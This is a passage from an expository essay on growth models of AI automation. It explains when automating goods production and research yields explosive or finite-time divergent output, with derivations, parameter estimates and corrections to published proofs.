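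Growth also depends on which goods machines can produce. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy where machines build all new machines without human help, but consumer goods still need workers. If consumer goods have a Cobb-Douglas production function in which capital's exponent is 0.4, a capital stock growing at 5% raises consumption by 2% a year. If machines keep getting better at building machines, consumption growth accelerates without limit. But if capital and labor are complements in making consumer goods, additional machines raise consumption little, and its growth rate depends on labor-saving improvements in that sector.

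### Why output stays finite

None of these models produces a singularity, because the growth rate of capital depends on output per unit of capital, which technology limits. With full automation, this ratio equals A. In the Cobb-Douglas case, it is below A once there is more than one unit of capital per worker. In Nordhaus's model with effective labor fixed, it is at most a fixed multiple of A (4A if ε is 2) once effective capital exceeds effective labor.

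The argument also relies on A growing independently of capital. Human researchers produce A, and their number does not depend on how rich the economy is. The highest value A reaches by any given date therefore sets a maximum growth rate for capital up to that date. Capital that grows at a finite rate for a finite time remains finite. The maximum growth rate is higher for later dates, so growth can accelerate forever without capital becoming infinite in finite time.

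This requires A to stay finite, which it does with a fixed number of researchers as long as φ is no greater than 1. If φ were above 1, technology would reach infinity at a finite date even without automation. Automation might also free factory workers to become researchers, which would speed up discovery, but only until everyone who could do research was doing it.

Even a small effect of output on technology changes the type of explosion. Take the AK economy with A at 0.4, and suppose that people no longer improve technology at all, but that every 1% increase in capital raises A by 0.1%, perhaps because using more machines teaches firms how to build better ones. Output growth starts at 5.5%, below the 7% in the earlier example. After 100 years it is 26%, compared with 71%. But the equation for capital is now

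dK/dt = 0.1·K^1.1 − 0.05·K

with K starting at 1, and its solution diverges in year 139. The economy with the faster start never diverges.

Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) model this kind of feedback in *Data-Driven Automation*. Producing goods generates data, such as records of how people carry out a task, and firms use the data to train AI. More data makes capital more productive in automated tasks and makes it worthwhile to automate others. Output then rises, which generates more data. If capital can accumulate, output becomes infinite at a finite date, even when tasks are strongly complementary, additional data brings steeply diminishing returns and machines wear out quickly. Unlike in Nordhaus's model, capital and labor don't have to be substitutes along the way. If the capital stock is fixed, though, the last part of automation is slow. The share of tasks that people do falls only as a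 power of time, so each halving takes longer than the one before.

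## Automating all research

Aghion and colleagues also work through the opposite case, in which people produce all goods and services and machines do all the research. The equations are

Y = AL

dA/dt = K·A^φ

The workforce L and the saving rate s are fixed, and capital now consists of the computers, instruments and laboratories that make discoveries. A Type II explosion follows if the research feedback φ is positive.

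This result holds even though people still do every task in making goods and their number never changes. Output per worker equals A, which has no ceiling as long as new ideas keep coming. Automating goods production gave only a Type I explosion because a fixed number of people produced the ideas. Here machines produce the ideas, and the economy can build more machines as better technology raises output.

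The value of φ determines how technology's growth rate changes when technology and capital both double. Output doubles, so investment doubles too, and capital keeps growing at the same rate. Research produces 2^(1+φ) times as many new ideas a year. If φ is 0, that is twice as many, so technology also keeps growing at the same rate. If φ is 0.5, it is 2.8 times as many, and technology's growth rate rises by 41%. If φ is −0.5, it is 1.4 times as many, and the growth rate falls by 29%.

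### The proof

Aghion and colleagues simplify the algebra by ignoring depreciation and choosing units in which s times L equals 1. The two growth rates are then:

growth rate of A = (K/A)·A^φ

growth rate of K = A/K

Technology must eventually grow faster than capital. If both grew at the same rate, K/A would be constant, and so would capital's growth rate. But technology's growth rate would rise, because A^φ rises, so the two rates can't stay equal. Capital can't keep growing faster than technology either, because K/A would then keep rising, which lowers capital's growth rate and raises technology's.

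Once technology is ahead, A/K rises, and capital's growth rate rises with it. The extra capital goes into research, so technology's growth rate rises as well, though it may dip first if technology starts far ahead. Rising growth rates alone would be compatible with a Type I explosion. To show that they rise fast enough for a Type II explosion, Aghion and colleagues multiply them together. K/A and A/K cancel, so the product is exactly A^φ. Technology's growth rate is the larger of the two, so its square must be greater than the product:

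growth rate of A > A^(φ/2)

If the two sides were equal, this would be the equation dx/dt = x^(1+p) with p = φ/2. Its solution diverges at a finite date for any positive p. Technology, A, grows faster than this solution, so it also diverges at a finite date, and so does output, which is A times a fixed workforce.

The exponent φ/2 is exact in the long run, when technology grows 2/(2 − φ) times as fast as capital. For example, if φ is 0.5 and technology starts out growing at 2% a year and capital at 1.5%, output would be 16 times its initial level after 100 years and growing at 4% a year. After 180 years it would be 10,000 times its initial level and growing at 20% a year, and it would become infinite in year 200.

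### Diminishing returns in research

So far, twice as many machines have made discoveries twice as fast. If machines duplicate some of each other's work, capital's exponent β is less than 1:

dA/dt = K^β·A^φ

Doubling both stocks now multiplies the yearly number of new ideas by 2^(β+φ). Growth accelerates only if that number more than doubles, so the condition for a Type II explosion becomes β + φ > 1. If β is 0.7, φ must exceed 0.3. Trammell and Korinek give the same condition and add that full automation isn't needed if capital and researchers are substitutes, because research then doesn't require people.

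If research tasks are complements, though, machines have to do all of them to cause an explosion. Aghion and colleagues consider a fixed number of researchers who concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks as machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining ones each year. With ε at ½, φ at 0.5 and 1% of the remaining tasks automated each year, technology grows at a steady 4%, whereas full automation would cause an explosion.

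### Fishing out and the burden of knowledge

Economists have two main explanations for why ideas might get harder to find. One is fishing out, which means that researchers discover the easy ideas first, so the remaining ones take more work. The other, which Benjamin Jones developed in 2009, is the burden of knowledge, which means that newcomers have to learn more before they can contribute as a field advances. Jones found that inventors were older at their first patent and that research teams had generally become larger.

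Aghion and colleagues suggest that an AI might escape the burden of knowledge, which comes from the limits of human cognition. It could take in much more of a field's literature than any person, and a copy of it would know everything the original knew. But fishing out would presumably still affect an AI, because automating research doesn't change which ideas are left to find. An estimate of φ from human research could therefore be too pessimistic for automated research, by an amount that depends on how much of the difficulty comes from the burden of knowledge.

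### How hard ideas are to find

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017), Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured how much growth the United States gets from each researcher. They measured research output as the growth of total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that additional capital and labor don't explain. They measured input as the number of researchers that investment in research, software and other intellectual property could have hired at the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. That number has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has fallen by a little under half. Growth per researcher, which they call research productivity, is therefore 41 times lower, halving about every 13 years.

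They then compared this decline with the pace of progress. Total factor productivity grew by about 1.5% a year while research productivity fell by about 5% a year, so each 1% of progress made the next 1% more than 3% harder to achieve. The ratio of the rate of decline to the rate of growth equals 1 − φ. The table gives some of their results and the implied values of φ. It includes two estimates for crops, based on different measures of research.

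| Field | Yearly change in research productivity | 1 − φ | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 | −2.4 |
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Corn yields, 1969–2009 | −9.9% or −6.2% | 7.2 or 4.5 | −6.2 or −3.5 |
| Cotton yields, 1969–2009 | −3.4% or +1.3% | 2.5 or −0.9 | −1.5 or 1.9 |
| Sales of listed firms, three decades | −11.1% | 1.1 | −0.1 |

Bloom and colleagues report in the 2020 published version of their paper that doubling chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. But density grew by about 35% a year, so the difficulty rose surprisingly little for each 1% of progress. The value of 0.8 can't be used in the model above, because doubling A there doubles output, and doubling chip density does not. The relevant estimate is the one for the whole economy, which Trammell and Korinek take from the published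 version to be about −2.

With φ near −2, automating research alone causes no explosion in this model, even if machines never duplicate each other's work. Doubling both technology and capital would halve the number of new ideas per year and cut technology's growth rate by three quarters. If the population grew by 1% a year, the formulas in Trammell and Korinek's review would give long-run technology growth of 0.33% a year with human researchers and 0.5% with machines. In the 2025 revision, they conclude that automating research would speed up an economic transformation but might not produce one on its own.

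Growth could still rise sharply for a while. If automation multiplied research input by 100 overnight and the input then stayed constant, technology growth would jump from 2% to 200% a year. With φ at −2, growth would fall back to 2% after about 17 years, by which time technology would be 4.6 times as advanced as at the start.

For an explosion, 1 − φ would have to fall from about 3 to below 1. If an AI's only advantage were escaping the burden of knowledge, that burden would have to account for about two thirds of the diminishing returns that human researchers face. Allowing for duplicated work among human researchers still leaves φ too low for an explosion. Bloom and colleagues tried an exponent of ¾ on research effort, which reduces the yearly fall in research productivity from 5.3% to 4.1% and implies a φ of about −1.6. But if the same duplication affects machines, the threshold for an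 explosion rises from φ = 0 to φ = 0.25.

### Two challenges to the estimate

In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) object that Bloom and colleagues infer the number of ideas from economic growth, which works only if ideas translate into growth at a constant rate. They matched patents to US firms from 1977 to 2021 and found that patents per dollar of research spending had risen. A firm that spent 1% more on research obtained about 0.26% more patents early in the period and 0.48% more by the 2010s. The link between a firm's patents and its productivity growth did not weaken, but the part of growth that patents don't explain fell.

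This seriously challenges −2 as a measure of how hard discovery is, though Fort and colleagues don't offer another value for φ, and patents cover only some ideas. It supports an explosion less than it appears to, because if something like regulation or market structure keeps new ideas from raising output, it will also limit the gains from machines that find ideas easily.

Trammell's *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* discusses another possibility, that firms may develop more products as the population grows, so that total research effort rises while the effort per product stays the same. Bloom and colleagues studied individual products partly to rule this out. But firms might replace a product once it gets too hard to improve, in which case the difficulty of improving old products is weak evidence about the economy as a whole. Trammell guesses that ideas getting harder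 to find explains most, but not all, of the decline in research productivity.

The alternative could make automated research weaker or stronger. There may be a maximum rate at which anyone can improve a product, however many researchers work on it. Automating research alone would then cause no explosion, and automating goods production as well would lead at most to double exponential growth, which is Type I. Or firms may always have spread their research over far too many products, and an economy that concentrated on a few could have had a Type II explosion without AI. Trammell considers this much less plausible, because it would mean that economies had been extraordinarily inefficient for a very long time.

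### An AI that improves itself

The argument for an explosion is stronger within AI research itself. Aghion and colleagues describe an AI that works on its own cognitive ability, C:

dC/dt = C^(1+φ)

C is both the existing technology, with exponent φ, and the researcher, with exponent 1, so it diverges if φ is positive. Trammell and Korinek note that φ would have to exceed 1 if the AI's ability did not also add to its research effort. No capital has to accumulate, so the loop could run on a fixed stock of computers.

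This φ describes how AI progress affects further AI progress, and it can differ greatly from the value for the whole economy. Researchers usually estimate it for software efficiency. If a new version of an AI needs half as much computing power, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. Ord therefore calls the result an efficiency explosion or labor explosion, and notes that there is still no model of an actual intelligence explosion. If λ is the exponent on research labor, progress accelerates when λ + φ > 1. Researchers usually write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/(1 − φ) is the returns to research effort.

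Most central estimates of r for AI software are above 1:

- Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) compared the pace of software progress with the growth in the number of human researchers behind it, and concluded that software was probably improving faster.
- *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, uses a value of 1.25, based on earlier estimates for areas such as computer vision and computer chess.
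- Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI, which Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill published in 2025.

The evidence is weaker than the central estimates suggest. Only one of the three 90% intervals behind the last figures lies entirely above 1, and the widest runs from 0.38 to 2.7. On average, λ is 1.40 and 1 − φ is 1.01, so φ is about zero and the acceleration comes from λ. Doubling the number of researchers would therefore have to more than double the pace of progress, whereas growth models normally assume that λ is at most 1. If λ were 1 and φ stayed the same, r would be just below 1. That calculation may understate r, since a lower λ would probably come with a higher φ in an estimate from the same data. *GATE* treats the ratio as more reliable than its parts.

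Chan and colleagues also give reasons why estimates of r could be too high or too low. Computing power grew rapidly during the years the data cover, so some of the apparent software progress may have come from larger machines and would not continue with a fixed stock of computing power. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training. The calculation also ignores the computing power experiments use. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models, the limited available data suggest that software alone can't cause an explosion. Even with r above 1, training runs of three months or more could turn a Type II explosion into a Type I explosion if nobody can shorten them indefinitely.

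AI research is not yet fully automated, but it is getting closer. Chan and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, showing that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March.

### From cognitive to physical work

An infinitely capable AI would not automatically make output infinite, because essential physical tasks would still limit it. But the AI could also invent better ways to do physical work. Aghion and colleagues model this with an equation for physical productivity, P:

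dP/dt = C^η·F(K, L)

F is the contribution of capital and labor, and the positive parameter η measures how much cognitive ability speeds up physical innovation. The paper concludes that P explodes along with C.

With fixed capital and labor, P becomes infinite at the singularity only if η is at least as large as φ. Otherwise, C is very large for too short a time, and P's total improvement before the singularity is finite. Suppose C and P both start at 1 and initially grow at 2% a year, with φ at 1, so that C becomes infinite in year 50. If η is ½, P has only tripled by then. If η is 1, P also becomes infinite in year 50, but most of its growth comes very late. When the AI is a million times as capable as at the start, physical productivity is only about 15 times its initial level.

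The value of η depends on how far thinking can replace experiments. Chan and colleagues point out that AI systems can test changes to AI software quickly, while progress in fields such as biology may depend on slower and more expensive feedback from the real world. This suggests that η is much smaller for biology than for software. A hard upper limit on P would rule out infinite output whatever the value of η.

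Other kinds of research could also provide the link to the rest of the economy. Davidson and colleagues find that automation can offset diminishing returns when advances in one field help researchers in others and higher output funds more research. An explosion then depends on the combined strength of these feedback loops, so no single field has to meet the condition for an explosion on its own.

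### Searching combinations of existing ideas

AI might cause a Type II explosion without replacing any researchers. Trammell and Korinek describe a model by the economists Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl, in which new ideas are combinations of old ones and AI helps people search for the useful ones. Ten ideas have 2^10, or 1,024, possible combinations, and twenty have more than a million. A researcher can use only A^φ of the A existing ideas, with φ between 0 and 1, and most combinations lead nowhere. The pace of discovery is proportional to

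((2^(A^φ))^κ − 1)/κ

where κ measures how strongly discoveries respond to the number of combinations. As κ approaches 0, discoveries rise only with the logarithm of that number. The logarithm is proportional to A^φ, which brings back the ordinary idea equation. If the number of usable ideas rises from 10 to 100, discoveries become 10 times as frequent with κ at 0 and about 1,000 times as frequent with κ at 0.1. For any κ above 0, the growth rate eventually rises faster than any power of A, and technology diverges at a finite date even with a fixed number of researchers.

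The effect of AI in this model depends on what it improves. A one-time increase in each researcher's output raises the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate. Access to more existing ideas, which search engines may already have provided, raises φ and lets a growing research workforce sustain faster growth. A lasting increase in κ from 0 to any positive value causes a Type II explosion. Agrawal and coauthors think AI is especially good at this kind of search and cite its use in finding promising combinations of chemicals for new drugs.

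Trammell and Korinek infer that κ is presumably 0 now, because growth has not exploded. But a small enough positive κ would produce nearly the same growth for a long time. With 100 usable ideas, discoveries are less than half a percent more frequent with κ at 0.0001 than with κ at 0. So we can't conclude from past growth that κ is exactly 0, and an explosion in this model would not strictly need AI.

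The model's bigger weakness is that it requires a positive φ, meaning that fishing out does not dominate, which conflicts with the estimate of −2 for the whole economy. The model also leaves out the cost of testing the combinations that AI selects. In drug development, Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity fell by 3.5% a year between 1970 and 2015, mostly before modern AI. Better search could reverse that trend, but a lasting rise in κ would require the number of successful drugs to keep rising as a power of the number of possible combinations, and researchers would still have to test the candidates in patients.

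## Automating part of both sectors

In the third example in their chapter, Aghion and colleagues let machines do only some of the tasks in each sector, and output can still become infinite at a finite date. The model combines the rule for capital accumulation with the Cobb-Douglas equations for goods and ideas:

Y = A^σ K^α L^(1−α)

dA/dt = K^β S^λ A^φ

Here α and β are again the automated shares of goods and research tasks. The workforce and the number of researchers are fixed, and φ is below 1. The type of growth then depends on a single number:

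γ = σβ / [(1−α)(1−φ)]

### Where γ comes from

Suppose technology doubles. Output first rises by a factor of 2^σ, but higher output also means more investment, and the additional capital raises output again. In the 2025 revision of their review, Trammell and Korinek add up these rounds by assuming that capital ends up proportional to output. K is then proportional to A^σ K^α, and solving for K gives

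K ∝ A^(σ/(1−α))

A 1% rise in technology therefore raises capital by σ/(1−α) percent in the long run. If σ is 1 and machines do half of the goods tasks (α = 1/2), doubling technology eventually quadruples capital.

Capital also affects technology, whose growth rate is proportional to K^β / A^(1−φ). If capital grows at a steady rate, this ratio is constant only when technology grows β/(1−φ) times as fast. So 1% more capital eventually raises technology by β/(1−φ) percent. Multiplying the two effects gives γ.

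If α, β and φ are all ½ and σ is 1, then γ is 2. Doubling technology quadruples capital, which then supports four times the original level of technology.

### Three outcomes, and a fourth with a growing workforce

With a fixed workforce, the outcomes are:

- If γ is above 1, there is a Type II explosion.
- If γ is exactly 1, output grows exponentially at a constant rate.
- If γ is below 1, growth slows toward zero, and output rises only as a power of time.

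At γ = 1, the saving rate has a permanent effect on the growth rate. For example, if φ = −2 and machines do all research tasks and two thirds of goods tasks, doubling the saving rate would raise the growth rate by 68%, according to the formula in Trammell and Korinek's 2023 review.

Population growth affects what happens at or below the threshold for a Type II explosion, although Aghion and colleagues' remark that it "would not change things" is true of the threshold itself. If γ is below 1, a growing workforce keeps output growing exponentially. For example, if φ is −2, research is fully automated and a third of goods tasks are automated, workforce growth of 1% a year sustains output growth of 2% a year.

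If γ is exactly 1, a fixed workforce produces a constant growth rate, and a larger workforce produces a higher one. A workforce that never stops growing therefore raises the growth rate without limit, which is a Type I explosion. Trammell and Korinek find this for an economy that automates only part of its research, and it also holds when both sectors are partly automated. The acceleration can be very slow. In the example with two thirds of goods tasks automated, workforce growth of 1% a year would take about 280 years to raise output growth from 3% to 6%.

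### Why both growth rates rise only if γ exceeds 1

The proof is easier without depreciation. Dividing each stock's yearly increase by the stock itself gives the two growth rates:

gK = s·L^(1−α)·A^σ / K^(1−α)

gA = S^λ·K^β / A^(1−φ)

These growth rates themselves rise or fall over time, at the following rates:

growth rate of gK = σ·gA − (1−α)·gK

growth rate of gA = β·gK − (1−φ)·gA

Capital's growth rate rises if gA/gK is above (1−α)/σ, and technology's rises if gA/gK is below β/(1−φ). Both can rise at once only if the first bound is lower than the second, which rearranges to γ > 1. If γ is below 1, the first bound is higher, and both growth rates fall when gA/gK is between the two. If γ is 1, the bounds coincide, and both growth rates are constant when gA/gK equals that shared value.

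The economy might start outside this range, but it won't stay there. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that gA/gK rises when it is below

(β + 1 − α) / (σ + 1 − φ)

and falls when it is above. This fraction adds the numerators and the denominators of the two bounds, and a fraction made in this way always lies between the original two. So an economy with γ above 1 eventually has both growth rates rising, wherever it starts.

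In the example with α, β and φ at ½, the bounds are ½ and 1, and the ratio of technology's growth rate to capital's approaches ⅔. If technology initially grows at 4% a year and capital at 1%, the ratio starts at 4. Technology's growth rate falls at first while capital's rises, and once the ratio drops below 1, both rise.

The proof in the appendix of Trammell and Korinek's 2023 review contains a slip at this point. It assumes that one growth rate can change direction only when the other does, so both must rise from the beginning if γ exceeds 1. In the example just given, technology's growth rate changes direction while capital's is already rising. The result still holds, because the rest of the proof works if it starts from the date when both rates are rising.

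### Why the growth diverges

Rising growth rates could still mean a Type I explosion. To rule that out, raise gK to the power 1−φ and gA to the power σ, and multiply them. All the powers of A cancel:

gK^(1−φ) · gA^σ = c·K^(σβ − (1−α)(1−φ))

Here c is a constant that depends on the saving rate, the workforce and the number of researchers. The exponent on K is positive exactly when γ is above 1.

Once both growth rates are rising, gA is less than β/(1−φ) times gK. Replacing gA with that multiple of gK makes the left side larger, and what remains is an inequality for capital alone:

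gK > c′·K^p, where p = [σβ − (1−α)(1−φ)] / (σ + 1 − φ)

and c′ is another positive constant. As with fully automated research, a growth rate that exceeds a positive power of the stock means divergence at a finite date. Capital therefore diverges, and technology and output diverge with it.

In the long run, capital's growth rate is proportional to K^p. If α, β and φ are all ½, p is 1/6. If capital starts out growing at 3% a year and technology at 2%, output initially grows at 3.5%. Output growth reaches 7% after 100 years and 35% after 180 years, and output becomes infinite in year 200.

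### What depreciation changes

Depreciation delays the explosion but doesn't change the threshold for it. Losing 5% of capital each year matters a lot when investment adds 8% to the stock, but very little when investment adds 300%.

A loss proportional to a stock can sometimes overcome feedback that is stronger than proportional. If dx/dt = x² − x, for example, x diverges from a starting value of 2 but shrinks to zero from a starting value of ½. An economy with γ above 1 avoids this because its knowledge doesn't decay. Capital may shrink at first, but technology keeps improving until investment exceeds depreciation. If knowledge also decayed at a constant rate, an economy that started too small would shrink even with γ above 1.

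### The mistake in the published proof

The 2019 chapter gives the correct threshold, but the last step of its proof, which collects the exponents, is wrong. Aghion and colleagues multiplied the two growth rates together, as they had for fully automated research. They concluded that if technology grows faster than capital, its growth rate exceeds A^((γ−1)/2), and that if capital grows faster, its growth rate exceeds K^((γ−1)/2).

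When α, β and φ are ½ and σ is 1, capital is the faster-growing stock and γ is 2. The published argument implies that capital's growth rate rises at least as fast as K^(1/2), but it rises only as K^(1/6). The conclusion still holds because any positive power of K is enough for divergence.

Philip Trammell noticed the error and supplied a correct proof. He reviewed the whole chapter in *Evaluation 2 of 'Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth'* (2023) for The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research papers. One of the economists had already corrected five mistakes in an online copy, and Trammell found five more while writing the review. None of them overturned the chapter's central conclusions, but Trammell thought they made it harder to trust any result one had not checked.

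Charles Jones was glad that the correct proof was not trivial, but he suspected there was a cleaner one and came to regard the problem as a good test for AI models. In December 2025, OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 Pro produced a proof that Jones called elegant. He published it in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (2026), with a note saying he wished he had thought of it himself in 2017. The prompt had already defined γ and stated that a singularity occurs when γ exceeds 1, so the model had to prove the threshold but did not have to find it.

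The proof replaces capital and technology with k = K^(1−α) and a = A^(1−φ). Without depreciation, the two equations become

dk/dt = c1·a^n, where n = σ/(1−φ)

da/dt = c2·k^m, where m = β/(1−α)

with c1 and c2 constant. Each stock's growth now depends only on the other stock, and m times n equals γ, which the AI model's explanation calls the "loop gain" of the feedback between capital and ideas.

The next step is to get an equation in a alone. The posted proof does this by differentiating a second time, but dividing the first equation by the second and integrating is quicker. For large values, k is proportional to a^((n+1)/(m+1)), so

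da/dt ∝ a^(m(n+1)/(m+1))

This diverges at a finite date if the exponent is above 1, that is, if m(n+1) > m+1. Subtracting m from both sides gives mn > 1, which is the condition γ > 1. If α, β and φ are ½ and σ is 1, then m is 1 and n is 2, so the exponent is 1.5.

### How much automation is enough

The results so far hold for any σ. Suppose that σ is 1 and φ is −2, the value of φ that Bloom and colleagues' data suggest for the whole US economy. Then γ = β/[3(1−α)]. If machines do all research, an explosion requires them to do more than two thirds of goods tasks. If firms automate both sectors equally, it requires machines to do more than three quarters of the tasks in each.

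The table shows what happens around the first threshold. In each row, machines do all research and capital does not wear out. Output initially grows at 3% a year, with technology and capital already growing in their long-run proportion.

| Goods tasks automated | γ | Output growth after 100 years | Output becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.83 | 2.6% | never |
| 66.7% | 1 | 3% | never |
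| 70% | 1.11 | 3.2% | after about 1,370 years |
| 80% | 1.67 | 4.1% | after about 370 years |
| 90% | 3.33 | 5.4% | after about 220 years |

Crossing the threshold makes little difference at first. After a century, the economy with 70% automation is growing only slightly faster than the one with 60%, though the first will eventually diverge and the second will slow down. Real automation would probably also raise the initial growth rate, an effect the table leaves out.

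Today's economy is well below the threshold. In a Cobb-Douglas model, α equals capital's share of income, which Trammell and Korinek put at about a third. With α at ⅓ and φ at −2, γ is only ½ even if machines do all research.

Automating some goods production relaxes the condition on φ. Automating research alone causes an explosion only if φ is above 0. If machines also do a third of goods tasks, φ only has to be above −½, and if they do half, it only has to be above −1.

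*Explosive growth from AI automation* derives nearly the same threshold from a model in which a fixed share of output goes to research. Growth explodes in that model if the returns to research and the returns to accumulable inputs add up to more than 1. Erdil and Besiroglu take the returns to research to be about 0.32, so the returns to accumulable inputs need to be only more than about 0.68. When σ = 1 and research is fully automated, this condition is the same as γ > 1, with 1/(1−φ) as the returns to research and α as the returns to accumulable inputs.

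The threshold would be lower if data on human researchers understate the returns to research. Trammell and Korinek cite work by Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu, who argue that researchers' average ability fell as a larger share of the population went into research. Automated research could avoid this by running many copies of the best model. After correcting for the decline in ability, Ekerdt and Wu estimate returns of about 3/5, compared with the 1/3 implied by Bloom and colleagues' data. If machines did all research, they would then need to do only 40% of goods tasks. That is not far above capital's current share of income, so the estimate of research returns matters as much as the forecast of automation.

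#### What technology improves

These thresholds assume that σ stays at 1 as firms automate, which requires technology to improve the tasks machines do as much as the tasks people do. If technology made only human labor more effective, σ would equal 1−α and the two would cancel in the formula, leaving γ = β/(1−φ). Partially automating goods production would then not bring an explosion any closer, and with φ at −2, γ could never exceed ⅓.

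*Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* derived a similar condition in 2000, well before the work by Aghion and colleagues. It combined capital accumulation with a research equation and found that the stocks of capital and innovation both diverge if their exponents in research add up to more than 1. In the notation used here, the condition is β + φ > 1, which is equivalent to γ > 1 when σ equals 1−α. The paper emphasized that capital and past innovation can produce an explosion together when neither could alone.

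For machines that are also improving, a σ of 1 seems the more natural choice. In that case, however negative φ is, γ exceeds 1 if machines do at least some research and people do few enough of the goods tasks. For example, if φ is −10 and machines do a tenth of research tasks, people would have to do less than 1% of goods tasks for γ to exceed 1. An AI that could do every task in both sectors would therefore always cause a Type II explosion in this model. Trammell thought this could have been the chapter's headline result and regretted that the economists had never quite stated it.

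### A threshold for advancing AI

So far, α and β have been fixed numbers, but AI would probably raise both at once. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) connect them through an automation index, I, the complexity of the hardest task that machines can do. They suggest measuring a task's complexity by the amount of computation it requires. As computing improves, the index rises and machines can take over more tasks in both sectors.

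Φ(I) is the share of goods tasks below this level of complexity, and Γ(I) is the corresponding share of research tasks. The two can differ, for instance because research tasks may on average be more complex. Proposition 11 in the paper states that technology and output diverge at a finite date once the index is high enough that

Γ(I) / [(1 − Φ(I))(1 − θ)] > 1

where θ is the research feedback, here called φ. This is the condition γ > 1 with σ at 1, Φ(I) as α and Γ(I) as β.

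Suppose φ is −2. If machines can do 80% of goods tasks and half of research tasks, the left side is 0.83 and there is no explosion. If better computers raise these shares to 90% and 60%, the left side rises to 2 and there is an explosion. Research is still far from fully automated, but cutting the human share of goods tasks from 20% to 10% is enough to double γ.

The proposition assumes an elasticity of 1, a constant saving rate, no depreciation, a fixed division of capital between the sectors and a fixed supply of workers in each. To prove it, Korinek and Suh suppose that automation stops when the economy passes the threshold. Trammell and Korinek's proof shows that even this economy diverges. The actual economy continues to automate and produces at least as much, so it diverges too.

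Wages also become infinite in this model. Korinek and Suh show that one more worker in goods production always adds at least A to output, and A diverges. In their simpler model, where technology does not improve, wages collapse when machines can do every task. Technical progress can therefore make workers better off even if automation has ended the labor scarcity that kept their wages high, as long as workers still earn what they add to output.

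### An elasticity of exactly 1

Partial automation can cause an explosion in this model because, with an elasticity of exactly 1, enough capital can make up for any shortage of labor. If machines do 90% of goods tasks and begin doing a million times as much of each, while people do no more than before, output rises about 250,000-fold. The human tasks reduce the gain but don't limit how large it can be. The same is true of research, where more computers can always compensate for a fixed number of scientists.

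If ε is even slightly below 1, as estimates for capital and labor suggest, output in both sectors has a ceiling for any given level of technology and partial automation. With ε at ½, the same millionfold increase in what machines do would raise output only about tenfold.

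## Which combinations of automation produce which outcome

Capital and labor can be complements, Cobb-Douglas or substitutes in goods production, and likewise in research, which makes nine combinations. The table gives the long-run outcome of each, following the 2023 review by Trammell and Korinek. Full automation is grouped with substitutes because production can do without people in either case. These outcomes are for an economy where the workforce is fixed, all new technology comes from the economy's own research, φ is below 1, and natural resources never run short.

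| | Complements in research | Cobb-Douglas research | Substitutes in research |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Complements in goods** | Growth slows | Type II if β + φ > 1 | Type II if β + φ > 1 |
| **Cobb-Douglas goods** | Growth slows | Type II if γ > 1 | Type II if γ > 1 |
| **Substitutes in goods** | Type I | Type II | Type II |

Where the table gives a condition, growth is steady if the two sides are equal and slows if the left side is smaller. β is larger in the last column than in the middle one because capital can take over all of research there. Its exponent is then the sum of the exponents that capital and researchers would otherwise have separately.

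In the first column, a fixed number of people limits the pace of research, however many computers they have. With φ at −2 and technology initially growing at 2% a year, technology takes 117 years to double and more than 900 years to double again. If goods production also needs people, output slows down with technology. Cobb-Douglas goods production magnifies each improvement through capital accumulation, but output still rises only as a power of time. (Economies like this have kept growing in practice because the number of researchers has grown.)

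With substitutes in goods production, the same slow research causes a Type I explosion. Discovery keeps raising the rate at which machines can build more machines, but the extra machines don't speed up discovery, so output is finite at every date.

The top row describes an economy that needs people to make goods but can use capital in research. Growth in this economy explodes only if β + φ exceeds 1. With φ at about −2, as estimated for the US economy, even fully automating research would not cause an explosion.

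Cobb-Douglas goods production relaxes this condition to γ > 1, because a 1% improvement in technology then raises capital by more than 1%.

### Machines that make and improve machines

In the last two cells of the bottom row, the explosion is Type II for any finite φ. This is surprising, since φ decides the outcome in the rows above. Without depreciation and with constant factors left out, the equations are

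dK/dt = sAK

dA/dt = K^β·A^φ

Dividing the first by the second and integrating gives, for large values,

K^β = [sβ/(2−φ)]·A^(2−φ)

and putting this into the equation for technology gives

dA/dt = [sβ/(2−φ)]·A²

The exponent no longer depends on the research feedback, φ. Technology's growth rate is proportional to its level, A, so technology becomes infinite at a finite date whether φ is 0.5 or −10.

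This is because capital can now keep growing without improvements in technology. With φ at −10, each doubling of technology means research needs 2,048 times as much input to keep technology growing at the same rate. An economy that needs workers could never supply that much by saving. But a stock of machines that reproduces itself grows exponentially even if technology does not improve, so it eventually overcomes any fixed power of A, the level of technology.

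φ still affects when output becomes infinite. The table shows how long this takes if capital initially grows at 10% a year and technology starts out growing in its long-run proportion to capital.

| Capital's exponent in research, β | φ = 0 | φ = −2 | φ = −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 years | 40 years | 120 years |
| 0.5 | 40 years | 80 years | 240 years |
| 0.1 | 200 years | 400 years | 1,200 years |

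An economy could automate all goods production and still be centuries from a singularity if machines contributed little to research. The parameter φ must also stay finite, because a limited number of useful ideas would cap A.

Full automation also counts as a case of substitutes only if the economy can build more of every other input. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines a case where the amount of computing power for research is fixed. In its model, an AI that perfectly replaces human researchers improves algorithms by combining cognitive labor with this computing power. If the two inputs are complements, computing power limits progress just as people do in the first column of the main table. If they are substitutes, better algorithms make it possible to run more AI researchers, which can make up for the lack of additional computing power.

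### Where the acceleration comes from

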